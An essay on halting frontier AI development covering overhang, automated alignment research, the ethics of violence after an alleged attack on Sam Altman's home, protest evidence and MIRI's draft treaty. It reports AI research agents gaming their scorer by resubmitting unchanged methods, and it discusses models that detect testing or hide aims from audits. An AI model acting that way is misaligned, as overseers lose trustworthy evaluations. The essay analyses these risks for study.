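Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, is the obvious thing to improve during a halt, and Bostrom's timing model depends mainly on how quickly such work reduces the risk. Governments could also set up new regulators and treaty bodies, and engineers could work on verification, which lets one party to an agreement check that another is keeping it. In Rob Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance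 Initiative, complains that many people who call verification impossible have thought about it for less than a day. He recalls that when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their nuclear bomber fleets during the Cold War, someone eventually thought of sawing the planes in half on the runway, where spy planes could see the pieces.

A halt's effect on public understanding is harder to predict. Ord expects leaders to take the danger seriously once they can see it in existing systems instead of extrapolating, and an early halt would prevent that evidence from appearing. But he warns that if AI makes five years of progress in one year, societies may miss the small failures they usually learn from. Waiting for clearer evidence before halting is therefore risky, because progress may not stay gradual.

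### Overhang

Suppose governments forbid training runs larger than today's and restrict nothing else. Companies keep buying new chips, and researchers keep finding better methods, which they can test on small models. When the halt ends, a developer can use all these chips and methods at once, and capability jumps. Policy researchers call the unused stock an *overhang*.

In an invented example, the stock of chips doubles every year and better methods halve the computing needed for a given result, so what a developer can do grows fourfold each year. Over three years of ordinary development, people could study the new systems after each fourfold step. If chips and methods kept improving during a three-year halt, the developer would instead take a single 64-fold step when it ended. That step would only bring AI to where it would have been anyway, so the halt would still have delayed the danger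 by three years. But people would have lost the chance to study the systems in between, which is serious if, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, there is no second attempt. Ord adds that many developers could crowd just below the limit, ready to race when it lifts.

A halt that also froze the stock of chips would cut the step in this example from 64 to 8. Ord suggests extending restrictions to the handful of companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment. He also thinks a long moratorium could discourage speculative investment, which would slow the growth of the stock even without a legal limit. Ideas are harder to hold back than chips. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, so ideas could accumulate quickly during a halt that let laboratories use today's models to look for better methods.

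Developers also need not take the whole step at once. A factor of 64 is six doublings, so if regulators allowed one doubling every six months and examined the resulting models each time, the return would take three years. A limit on yearly gains in capability, one of Ord's ideas for where to draw the line, would have this effect. But a gradual return is possible only if the authority that imposed the halt is still in control when the halt ends. If the halt collapses because a major government withdraws, developers can take the whole step at once. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a halt that is likely to fail.

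### Can safety research continue without new frontier models?

Bostrom's advice to hurry towards the finished system and pause there rests on the belief that safety researchers learn most from the system itself. That belief has some merit, because some failures may not appear in weaker models, or may look too minor there for anyone to write a test. However, a halt on new models would leave researchers with the existing ones. The best evidence of what they could do with these is an August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026). Two of the three work at or with Anthropic, whose model did the research.

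They used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to retrain small, freely available models with roughly two to seven billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). The agents tackled ten known failures one at a time, including deception, power seeking, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and giving in to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared literature survey, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another AI system checked the code for shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. Each test measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour the training had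 closed. The program averaged these results so that failure to improve on any one test made the total score zero. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the agents reduced these failures and did not eliminate them. In follow-up runs on agreeing with users' mistakes, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

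Twenty-eight human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, had each published on at least one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The humans had one attempt and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky scores, so Chen and colleagues decline to call it a direct comparison. They also started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

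None of the main experiments needed a new frontier model. A halt that stopped large training runs but let people keep using current models would barely affect this kind of work, and capability would not advance in the meantime. That could matter a good deal, since Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will otherwise improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

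In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours making training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Companies hope each model will help align its successor in this way, but during a halt they would have no successor to practise on.

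The study covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that the larger danger lies in what nobody can measure directly. Nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, judge how much these reveal, and combine results whose errors may be linked. Linked errors make it more likely that every study misses the same problem. If ten studies of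 a new system each had an even chance of missing a hidden aim, and their errors were independent, all ten would miss it about once in a thousand times. If all ten instead relied on one assumption that had a one in ten chance of being false, and that would mislead every study if it were false, they would all miss the aim about one time in ten. AI-written research makes such mistakes harder to find, because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

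A halt would give reviewers time to work through all this research, but it would not let them learn by trial and error, as most sciences do. Bowkis and colleagues say that people can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than humans. Their co-author Geoffrey Irving expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence (Reed, 2026, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*). He thinks the companies' plans could work, but nobody has a strong argument that they will. More years of work on today's models would probably fix many known failures but might not settle whether those plans would work.

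### Would careful developers lose their lead?

A developer that is six months ahead and stops for a year while its rival carries on will finish the year six months behind. This is a good objection to one developer stopping alone, particularly if AI improves itself. Ord observes that a laboratory a year behind stays about a year behind when progress is steady, but that when progress accelerates sharply, the first to benefit could pull ahead by the equivalent of many years.

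If a halt lets a careless developer take the lead from a careful one, the added danger depends on how much care reduces the risk. If a careful developer's superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone and a careless one's had 30%, the change would add 20 percentage points of risk, and the halt would have to reduce risk a lot in other ways to make up for that. If nobody knows how to control such a system, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, it makes little difference who builds it. A halt that binds every serious competitor avoids the problem, but rivalry between the United States and China makes one hard to arrange.

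### Does safety work make things worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make nearly the opposite complaint in *AI Safety*. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. A decent bystander should refuse, because the chalk would only let her fall from higher up. The philosophers then assume that AI is certain to fail badly at some point, directly causing at least 10,000 deaths. They also assume that safety measures postpone this failure until AI is more powerful, and that the failure will then be worse. On those assumptions, safety measures do harm.

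Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, because safety depends on fallible people and needs near-perfect precision, whereas causing damage needs none. For much the same reasons, they doubt that people could limit the damage afterwards. Another view is that a mild disaster would change nothing and only a severe one would make people stop for good. They call this view somewhat naive but admit that they have no conclusive argument against it.

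The argument is much weaker if failure is not certain. Suppose that without safety work, failure is certain and does one unit of damage. If safety work raises the damage to 1.5 units but halves the chance of failure, the expected damage falls to 0.75. The argument also assumes that AI keeps getting more powerful, as the climber keeps climbing. During a halt she stays where she is, and a better grip can only help her. The argument is therefore a reason to halt, or to distrust safety work whose main effect is to let companies release more powerful systems. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention a ban on certain kinds of AI research as a possible consequence.

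In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American essay from before GPT-5, Tamlyn Hunt argues that safety measures can only lower the odds of disaster and that a superintelligence would exploit any gap. Hunt concludes that efforts to make AI safer amount to "enabling irresponsible development" and proposes a global pause for a collective debate. But if only perfect safety is enough, and perfect safety is impossible, then no outcome of the debate could justify ending the pause, so Hunt's argument supports a ban instead.

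### Pause or moratorium?

Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because development could then resume only if society found a compelling case for it, not merely because time had run out. A fixed end date is easier to agree to, since everyone knows the most they could lose, but it also lets companies have their chips and training plans ready for that date. A pause that ends when stated conditions are met is closer to a moratorium, because someone still has to judge whether the conditions hold.

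The opposite risk is that a moratorium stays in force after the danger has passed, and people die whom better medicine could have saved. Those deaths can't be undone, but the policy can change the following year, whereas nobody can reverse the launch of an AI that kills everyone. This favours the moratorium if the risk of extinction is more than slight.

It may be hard to keep a halt going, though. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Deconfusing pauses long term moratorium vs slowing AI*, one participant argues that a moratorium can last as long as the physical and social technologies for maintaining it improve faster than the world advances towards superintelligence. That condition is demanding because if better methods halved the necessary computing every year, a dangerous model would need about a thousandth of the hardware after ten years, and inspectors would have to look for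 far smaller sites. The participant also accepts that a moratorium would require drastically slowing part of science. Ord is more hopeful. He concedes that a moratorium could provoke a backlash, but thinks it could also come to seem normal. Nobody inspects every laboratory for human cloning, he says, but most researchers don't want to do it, so it doesn't happen.

### What would show that it is safe to resume?

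Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that no safety test could show that an AI system will stay safe. A system that always tells the truth and one that tells the truth only until it gains power over people would give the same answers in every test before then. The logic is correct, but it applies to everything. A bridge that will collapse next week would also fit all of today's measurements. Engineers trust bridges because they understand why they stay up, and nobody understands AI systems that well. Language models, unlike bridges, can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, as Arvan notes. So a record of good behaviour, however long, would not be enough to justify resuming research. Researchers would also need to explain why the behaviour should continue once the system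 is more capable and has more power.

They can at least test the people who would assess that explanation. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of safety papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. If reviewers keep missing the planted errors, they aren't qualified to certify that a superintelligence is safe.

Even with a reliable estimate of the risk, people would still have to decide how much to accept. Ord points out that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than died in the Second World War. He wants developers to meet the standards of evidence ordinarily required for imposing enormous risks on strangers.

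Developers are poor judges of whether they have met those standards, because they would profit from a finding that they had. Their current models may be no better at judging. Ord warns that a model with hidden aims could pass those aims on to the successor it helps to design, and the same model might also be writing the successor's safety report. He does not want Silicon Valley, or even the West, to decide whether to build superintelligence before most of the world has seriously considered it, and he thinks building it would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. Popular consent would be needed as well as technical evidence, because a majority can be wrong about whether a system is safe. No existing institution can speak for half of humanity, so anyone drafting a moratorium would have to name a body with the power to lift it and say what happens if its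 members cannot agree.

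## Does preventing extinction justify any means?

Even if extinction is the worst thing that could happen, a rule that people should prevent it by any means has problems. It would permit any act that lowers the chance of extinction, however slightly and whatever the act does to other people. A measure that cut the risk from AI by one percentage point but raised the risk of an unsurvivable war by two would fail by the rule's own standard, because it would make extinction more likely overall. Lives lost to prevention also count. If AI has a 10% chance of killing eight billion people, the expected loss is 800 million lives. On the person-affecting view, removing the whole risk by killing a billion people would be worse than the danger itself.

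If preventing extinction justified any means, it would do so for everyone, including people who oppose a halt. I. J. Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Someone who agreed with him could claim the right to do anything to people who wanted a halt, and those people could claim the same right in return. Each side would be acting on its own forecast, and at least one would be wrong.

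### The usual conditions on causing harm

Most ethical traditions let people cause some harm to prevent worse harm. Police officers may shoot a gunman, and a country may fight an invader. The law of self-defence and the just war tradition, which goes back to Augustine and Aquinas, set broadly similar conditions on such harm.

The harm must be *necessary*, meaning that nothing milder would work. It must also be *proportionate* to the part of the danger that the act would remove. People who argue from extinction often weigh the harm against the whole danger instead. The size of the risk can't justify an act that wouldn't reduce it, so the act must also have a *reasonable chance of success*. Most traditions also protect bystanders and allow force only against people responsible for the threat.

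The remaining condition, *legitimate authority*, concerns who may decide. Even when everyone's life is at stake, it guards against a predictable kind of error. Suppose a drastic act would do more harm than good, and 100 people could each carry it out. If each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, and they judge independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them goes ahead. When anyone can act alone, the person who acts tends to be the one who has made the biggest mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper.

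American courts apply similar tests when protesters break the law and plead necessity. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the defendants had disrupted a tax office in Tucson to protest American policy in El Salvador. A federal appeals court rejected their plea because the disruption would not itself stop any killing there and because they could still have lobbied Congress. The court did not need to decide whether they were right about the war.

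### Three theories of extreme cases

Some philosophers think these conditions can be relaxed when the stakes are high enough. *Act consequentialism* goes furthest, since it holds that the right act is the one with the best expected outcome and rules out nothing in advance. In theory, this seems to permit violence. With eight billion lives at stake, an act that killed ten people would save as many lives in expectation as it took if it lowered the chance of extinction by a little over one in a billion.

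But high stakes also multiply the harm if the act backfires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a one in a million chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and a one in a thousand chance of discrediting everyone who wants a halt, which would raise the risk by one point. Each point represents 80 million lives, so in expectation the attack saves 80 lives and loses 80,000. Raising the stakes increases both figures in the same proportion. For a consequentialist, then, the case for an attack depends mainly on whether it is more likely to help or to backfire, however great they believe the danger from AI to be.

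*Threshold deontology* holds that people have rights which others may not violate for the sake of a better outcome, unless the stakes are extreme. Robert Nozick left room for such an exception in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and the legal philosopher Michael Moore later defended one. Certain extinction would pass any plausible threshold, but it is less clear whether a chance of extinction would. If the threshold were a million deaths, and expected deaths counted the same as certain ones, lowering the risk by one in 8,000 would be enough to justify violating someone's rights. People could claim that much for speculative schemes. Since the theory is meant to protect people from this sort of arithmetic, its defenders have good reason to require strong evidence both that the catastrophe is coming and that the act would prevent it. Critics such as Larry Alexander argue that any threshold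 is arbitrary. That is a fair objection to the theory, but it does not help justify an act that would fall far short of any threshold.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argues that a political community may override even the ban on killing innocent people in a *supreme emergency*, a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, and the community must have no other way to resist it. His main example is the British bombing of German cities. He thinks the bombing was defensible while Britain stood almost alone against Nazi Germany and bombers were its only means of attack, but not once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war. Even in a supreme emergency, he says, leaders who order such killing remain guilty of a crime. He limits the exception to people acting on behalf of a community, and denies that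 private individuals may kill innocent people to save themselves.

Walzer accepts that leaders may have to gamble, because they cannot know what will happen if they hold back. His example also shows how badly they can misjudge the odds. In August 1941, David Butt, a British official, studied photographs taken from the bombers and found that, of the crews who reported attacking their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it.

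| Theory | Catastrophe near certain, harmful act would prevent it, nothing milder would | Catastrophe uncertain, harmful act unlikely to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Act consequentialism | Requires the act | Permits it only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, including the harm from backfiring |
| Threshold deontology | Permits it once the stakes pass the threshold | Forbids it, unless small chances of preventing vast harm count in full |
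| Supreme emergency | Permits it for political leaders, who remain guilty | Leaves leaders some room to gamble if the danger is imminent and they have no other means |

Extinction clearly meets Walzer's test of an unusual and horrifying danger. People disagree about whether it is imminent. Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within a year, while others doubt it will ever happen. But governments have barely tried laws or treaties, so nobody can yet say they have no other means. Someone acting alone who attacks an AI company belongs in the last column, however sure they are of the danger, because being right about the danger does not mean the attack would prevent it.

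### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It briefly set a security gate on fire and injured nobody, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Prosecutors say he had threatened to burn the building down and kill the people inside.

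Authorities allege that he travelled to California to kill Altman, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The stated motive was fear of AI. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that court documents describe writings about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". Prosecutors also say he was carrying a list of AI executives.

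On 5 May he pleaded not guilty in a state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. According to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026), he could be sentenced to between 19 years and life on the state charges. He also faces two federal charges, with maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years. His public defender, Diamond Ward, calls the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures and acted because of a mental health crisis, not a desire to harm anyone.

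At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion, which offers treatment in place of ordinary prosecution. The defence was not asking for diversion at that stage. Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to test whether there is enough evidence for a trial. No court had yet ruled on the prosecution's account.

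Altman responded by publishing a photograph of his husband and young son, hoping to evoke some empathy. He also wrote that the "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", and suggested that a critical magazine profile of him might have played a part. Prominent campaigners against superintelligence urged their supporters to stay peaceful. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, forbids violence at its protests. One online commenter reported hearing that PauseAI and another protest group, Stop AI, had both rejected the suspect's interest in violence, but gave no source.

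### Does the belief imply violence?

Some opponents of a halt think the attack followed from the belief that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that using force against people who were about to kill everyone on Earth would be defence of others, and that people who expect AI to cause extinction believe something close to this about AI developers. On this view, these people should either endorse violence or admit that they don't really believe what they say. Some critics go further and treat this as a reason to think the belief is false.

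Within days of the attack, Yudkowsky (2026) replied in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He dismisses the last step as an appeal to consequences, because whether a superintelligence would kill people does not depend on what a frightened person might do after hearing that it would.

His main reply is that violence could not achieve the end that supposedly justifies it. A halt must hold everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would also kill people in California. The people and companies involved are also replaceable. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would appoint someone else. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it had planned to use. Many researchers are looking for the same discoveries, so if one stopped work, another would make the discovery a few months later.

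Yudkowsky contrasts halting AI research with causes in which each small success counts. Preventing one coal-fired power station from opening leaves the world slightly cooler, but he argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die slightly later. He compares a believer who turns to violence to a parent who kills puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer. However certain the parent is of the diagnosis, the cruelty does nothing for the child. He adds that people who feared nuclear war in 1945 worked for controls on the spread of nuclear weapons rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove they were serious. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually cooperated on those controls.

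He does support the use of force by states. He proposes an international treaty that would confine the specialised chips used for large AI systems to a limited number of data centres, where they would run only under international supervision. States would have to enforce the treaty, by military means as a last resort. He thinks most people rightly see a difference between this and private violence. A good law comes from a short list of known sources, and people can learn what it requires and avoid punishment, which they can't do when attackers choose their own targets and rules. The aim is to make the threat so clear that states rarely have to carry it out.

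Belief in extinction does not logically imply violence without the further premise that violence would help. A separate charge is that constant talk of extinction will eventually lead some unstable person to violence. The Altman case may turn out to be an example. Yudkowsky answers that leaders should ask their followers to behave but cannot be expected to succeed every time, given how common mental illness is. He also thinks it would be foolish to stop discussing a danger to everyone because one person might react violently.

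He is right that silence would be too great a sacrifice. But speakers can do more than disavow violence afterwards. They can say, as forcefully as the evidence allows, that a company's product may kill everyone, without calling its staff murderers, which invites listeners to think of them as legitimate targets.

### Would violence be wrong even if it worked?

Yudkowsky's critics noticed that his reply depends heavily on violence being useless. According to one commenter, some readers asked whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it were practical. Yudkowsky denied having said that it would be and pointed to his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argued there that evolution has given people minds that readily find noble reasons for seizing power or hurting rivals. Someone who knows this about themselves should distrust any reasoning that ends in "so I must do something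 terrible", even if they cannot find the mistake. A consequentialist can therefore have good reason to treat some acts as forbidden.

In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky deliberately argued that violence would be ineffective, because that argument should persuade even people unmoved by moral appeals. This is a sensible way to address a potential attacker, but it makes the moral case depend on a political prediction that several commenters disputed. One, who was defending local regulation and not violence, argued that closing a leading laboratory could gain months for legislation or safety research, and that local efforts can add up. This weakens the claim that only a worldwide halt has any value. If delay is worth something, as it is in most of Bostrom's timing models, Yudkowsky cannot rely on replaceability alone. Another commenter suggested that terrorism might help indirectly, by drawing attention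 to the cause or frightening people into changing their behaviour.

A third commenter thought the puppy comparison was unfair to an attacker's reasoning, because Altman has some influence on the race to build AI, while puppies have nothing to do with cancer. A closer comparison would be a parent who attacks smokers, hoping to prevent a child's cancer from returning. Smoking does cause cancer, but the attack still wouldn't protect the child.

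Violence would still be wrong if it gained a little time. An engineer at an AI company usually contributes a little to an uncertain danger, often while believing that the work will save lives. That falls well short of what normally makes someone a legitimate target, such as being about to shoot someone. The attacker would also be imposing a private forecast on people who had no say in it, which is what critics accuse AI companies of doing. Another commenter argued more broadly that people most need to be able to trust one another in an emergency, but wasn't sure that this held in every extreme case. It holds here because a halt would require rival governments, companies and scientists to cooperate for years, and they are unlikely to do so with people whose restraint depends on their latest estimate of what works.

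A different objection to Yudkowsky's account of law is that states do not always act lawfully. One commenter cites the English Civil War, in which Parliament justified fighting the king by saying that he had broken the established rules. Another, who lives in Russia, describes laws written so broadly that everyone breaks them, which lets officials punish whomever they choose. People can neither predict nor avoid that kind of force, even though it comes from a state.

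These objections are correct, and they matter for anyone designing a halt, because the qualities Yudkowsky values belong to the rule of law and a treaty enforced by lawless governments would lack them. But the objections do not make a private attacker any more predictable. Another participant asks what should happen if lawmakers refuse to act. Force would still be impractical, because AI is a military priority for the United States and China, and defeating both would be much harder than winning a vote. People in a democracy can also still publish, strike, sue and stand for office, so a slow legislature does not make violence necessary.

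### Evidence on violent and nonviolent campaigns

Yudkowsky says that statistics favour nonviolent movements, especially in countries with functioning police, but he cites none, and several commenters asked for them. The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. For *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they compiled 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved its whole stated goal within a year of its peak and clearly contributed to that result. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

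Their main explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, because more are willing to march than to fight. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members, four times as many as the average violent one. Large, varied crowds are also more likely to include friends and relatives of soldiers and officials, who may then refuse orders. Both kinds of campaign have done worse recently. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, and only 8% of violent ones.

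Other researchers dispute how much these numbers prove. Small peaceful movements that fail may leave few records, which would make nonviolence look better than it is. People may also take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is already hopeless, so violent campaigns would fail more often even if violence made no difference. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for features such as the type of government and still found an advantage for nonviolence, but no adjustment can be complete. The categories are also rough. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that many uprisings usually described as nonviolent had included rioting, and that rioting was associated with political liberalisation. The figures are therefore better evidence that mass movements succeed more often than armed struggle than that occasional rioting harms a mass movement.

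None of these campaigns resembles one person attacking an executive. Terrorism is a closer comparison. Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) examined 28 groups that the American government had designated as terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved only 3 of their 42 policy goals. Groups that mainly attacked civilians did worst, apparently because the public concluded that they wanted to destroy society and that concessions would be pointless. The sample is small, and other scholars have questioned how Abrahms judged success, but his findings give little reason to expect that frightening people will change policy.

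A halt needs laws, so public opinion matters particularly. Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black protests in the United States in the 1960s. Because people riot less in the rain, he used rainfall to separate the effect of protests from other local differences. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, while nonviolent protests earlier in the decade had increased support for the Democrats. Orazani and colleagues (2021) pooled laboratory experiments in which people read about protests and then rated the cause. Nonviolent protest raised support modestly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and violence had no clear effect.

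One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had reviewed this literature and was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. Others thought even that was too confident, because journals may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works and successful movements tend to play down their own violence. There is some evidence for a *radical flank effect*, in which extremists make moderates look more reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found it in experiments in 2022, but their participants read about organisations they had no reason to fear. After a real attack, opponents have every incentive to blame the whole movement. Yudkowsky says that some opponents were taunting campaigners for their restraint even before the attack on Altman, which he takes as a sign that they expected violence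 to help their own side. One of the posts he cites was apparently a joke making much the same point as he does.

Attacks on technology itself have an even poorer record. Theodore Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 in a campaign against industrial society from 1978 to 1995, while personal computers and the internet spread. In *Stop the Machines* (2025), Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Bath, traces later anti-technology extremism to insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. These groups reject modern technology or the civilisation that depends on it. Most people who fear extinction from AI reject neither, and many hope for a safe superintelligence one day. Treating the two as one movement is therefore misleading, though someone in crisis could still draw ideas from both.

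### The costs of lawful means

Laws also depend on force, as Yudkowsky admits. Under a halt, people could lose their equipment and their work, and those who defied it could lose their freedom. A halt might also delay medicine that some of them need. The conditions on harmful means therefore apply to governments too. A legislature has an authority that a lone attacker lacks, but it must still show that the restrictions are necessary, proportionate and likely to work.

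Prison terms are easiest to defend when people can tell in advance which acts are crimes. A company knows whether it is running ten thousand specialised chips, but a mathematician may not know whether a paper on more efficient training will help someone build a dangerous model five years later. If the law punished "advancing AI capabilities" without defining it, honest researchers could not be sure of avoiding punishment, and officials could choose whom to prosecute. A halt enforced this way would be uncomfortably similar to the Russian laws that Yudkowsky's commenter described.

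Governments have tried to limit inquiry before. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never seen a classified document. In 1979 the government used this law to obtain an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so the injunction had restrained the press without keeping the information secret. AI research would be harder to contain because far more people work on it and much of it is already public.

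The need for surveillance depends largely on how much hardware a dangerous project requires. Yudkowsky rejects the claim that a ban would need a worldwide tyranny. He points out that countries slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without making everyone answer to inspectors, and that few people would notice a rule against spending billions on an illegal data centre. His argument is persuasive as long as such projects cost billions. If the necessary hardware kept shrinking, inspectors would have to watch universities, small firms and eventually private homes. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what it would take to stop any individual from using a technology that could destroy civilisation, and describes a system in which everyone wears a device that continuously records them. He acknowledges how badly a government could misuse such a system.

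Even a democracy can keep an intrusive power for years without good evidence that it works. After the attacks of September 2001, American intelligence agencies collected records of most domestic telephone calls, from 2006 under the Patriot Act. The public learned the details only in 2013, through a leak. In January 2014, an independent federal oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Legislators who wanted to monitor AI research could give a similar board access from the first day, and make the monitoring powers expire unless the board found that they were working.

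## What would a halt have to control?

How intrusive a halt has to be depends on what it must control. AI developers make progress by expanding or improving five inputs: the chips and running time used to train a model (*compute*), the methods by which it learns (*algorithms*), the material it learns from (*data*), people with rare skills, and the AI systems that developers increasingly use to do the research. If a halt restricts only some of these inputs, developers can still make progress through the others.

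Better methods would let developers get around a cap on compute alone. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took 2.8 million hours of chip time to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). It performed at least as well as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had taken 30.8 million hours on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but even a much higher one would be well below Llama's.

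Better data can also replace compute. In *distillation*, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute. So if a halt let anyone use a powerful model without limit, they could train other models on its output.

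*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, few enough that governments might be able to track them. Tracking people helps only while they do most of the research. AI systems doing that work would be harder to track, because anyone with a copy of a capable model can make more, and small models run on ordinary computers. But Scher thinks closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

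### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, have drafted a treaty meant to cover all of these inputs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a moratorium that could last for decades. The researchers offer its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

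The United States and China would run the treaty as the first members of an Executive Council, which would have to agree unanimously on any new decision. A technical body would handle the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The unanimity rule stops either country from relaxing the treaty alone, but it also lets either one block a tightening that the other thinks urgent.

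Members would have 120 days to gather their AI chips into declared sites that inspectors could visit. The rule would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do, but would need approval to move them.

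The limits on training use FLOP, a count of single arithmetic operations.

| Compute used | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Anyone may train a model without permission |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers must hand over code and data in advance, use only listed techniques and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
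| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover models that companies were already training in 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Compute is a rough substitute, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the size of a training run as only "sometimes a proxy for risk".

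The chip limit and the training limits work together. On optimistic assumptions, an uninspected set of 16 H100s could reach the lower training threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24.

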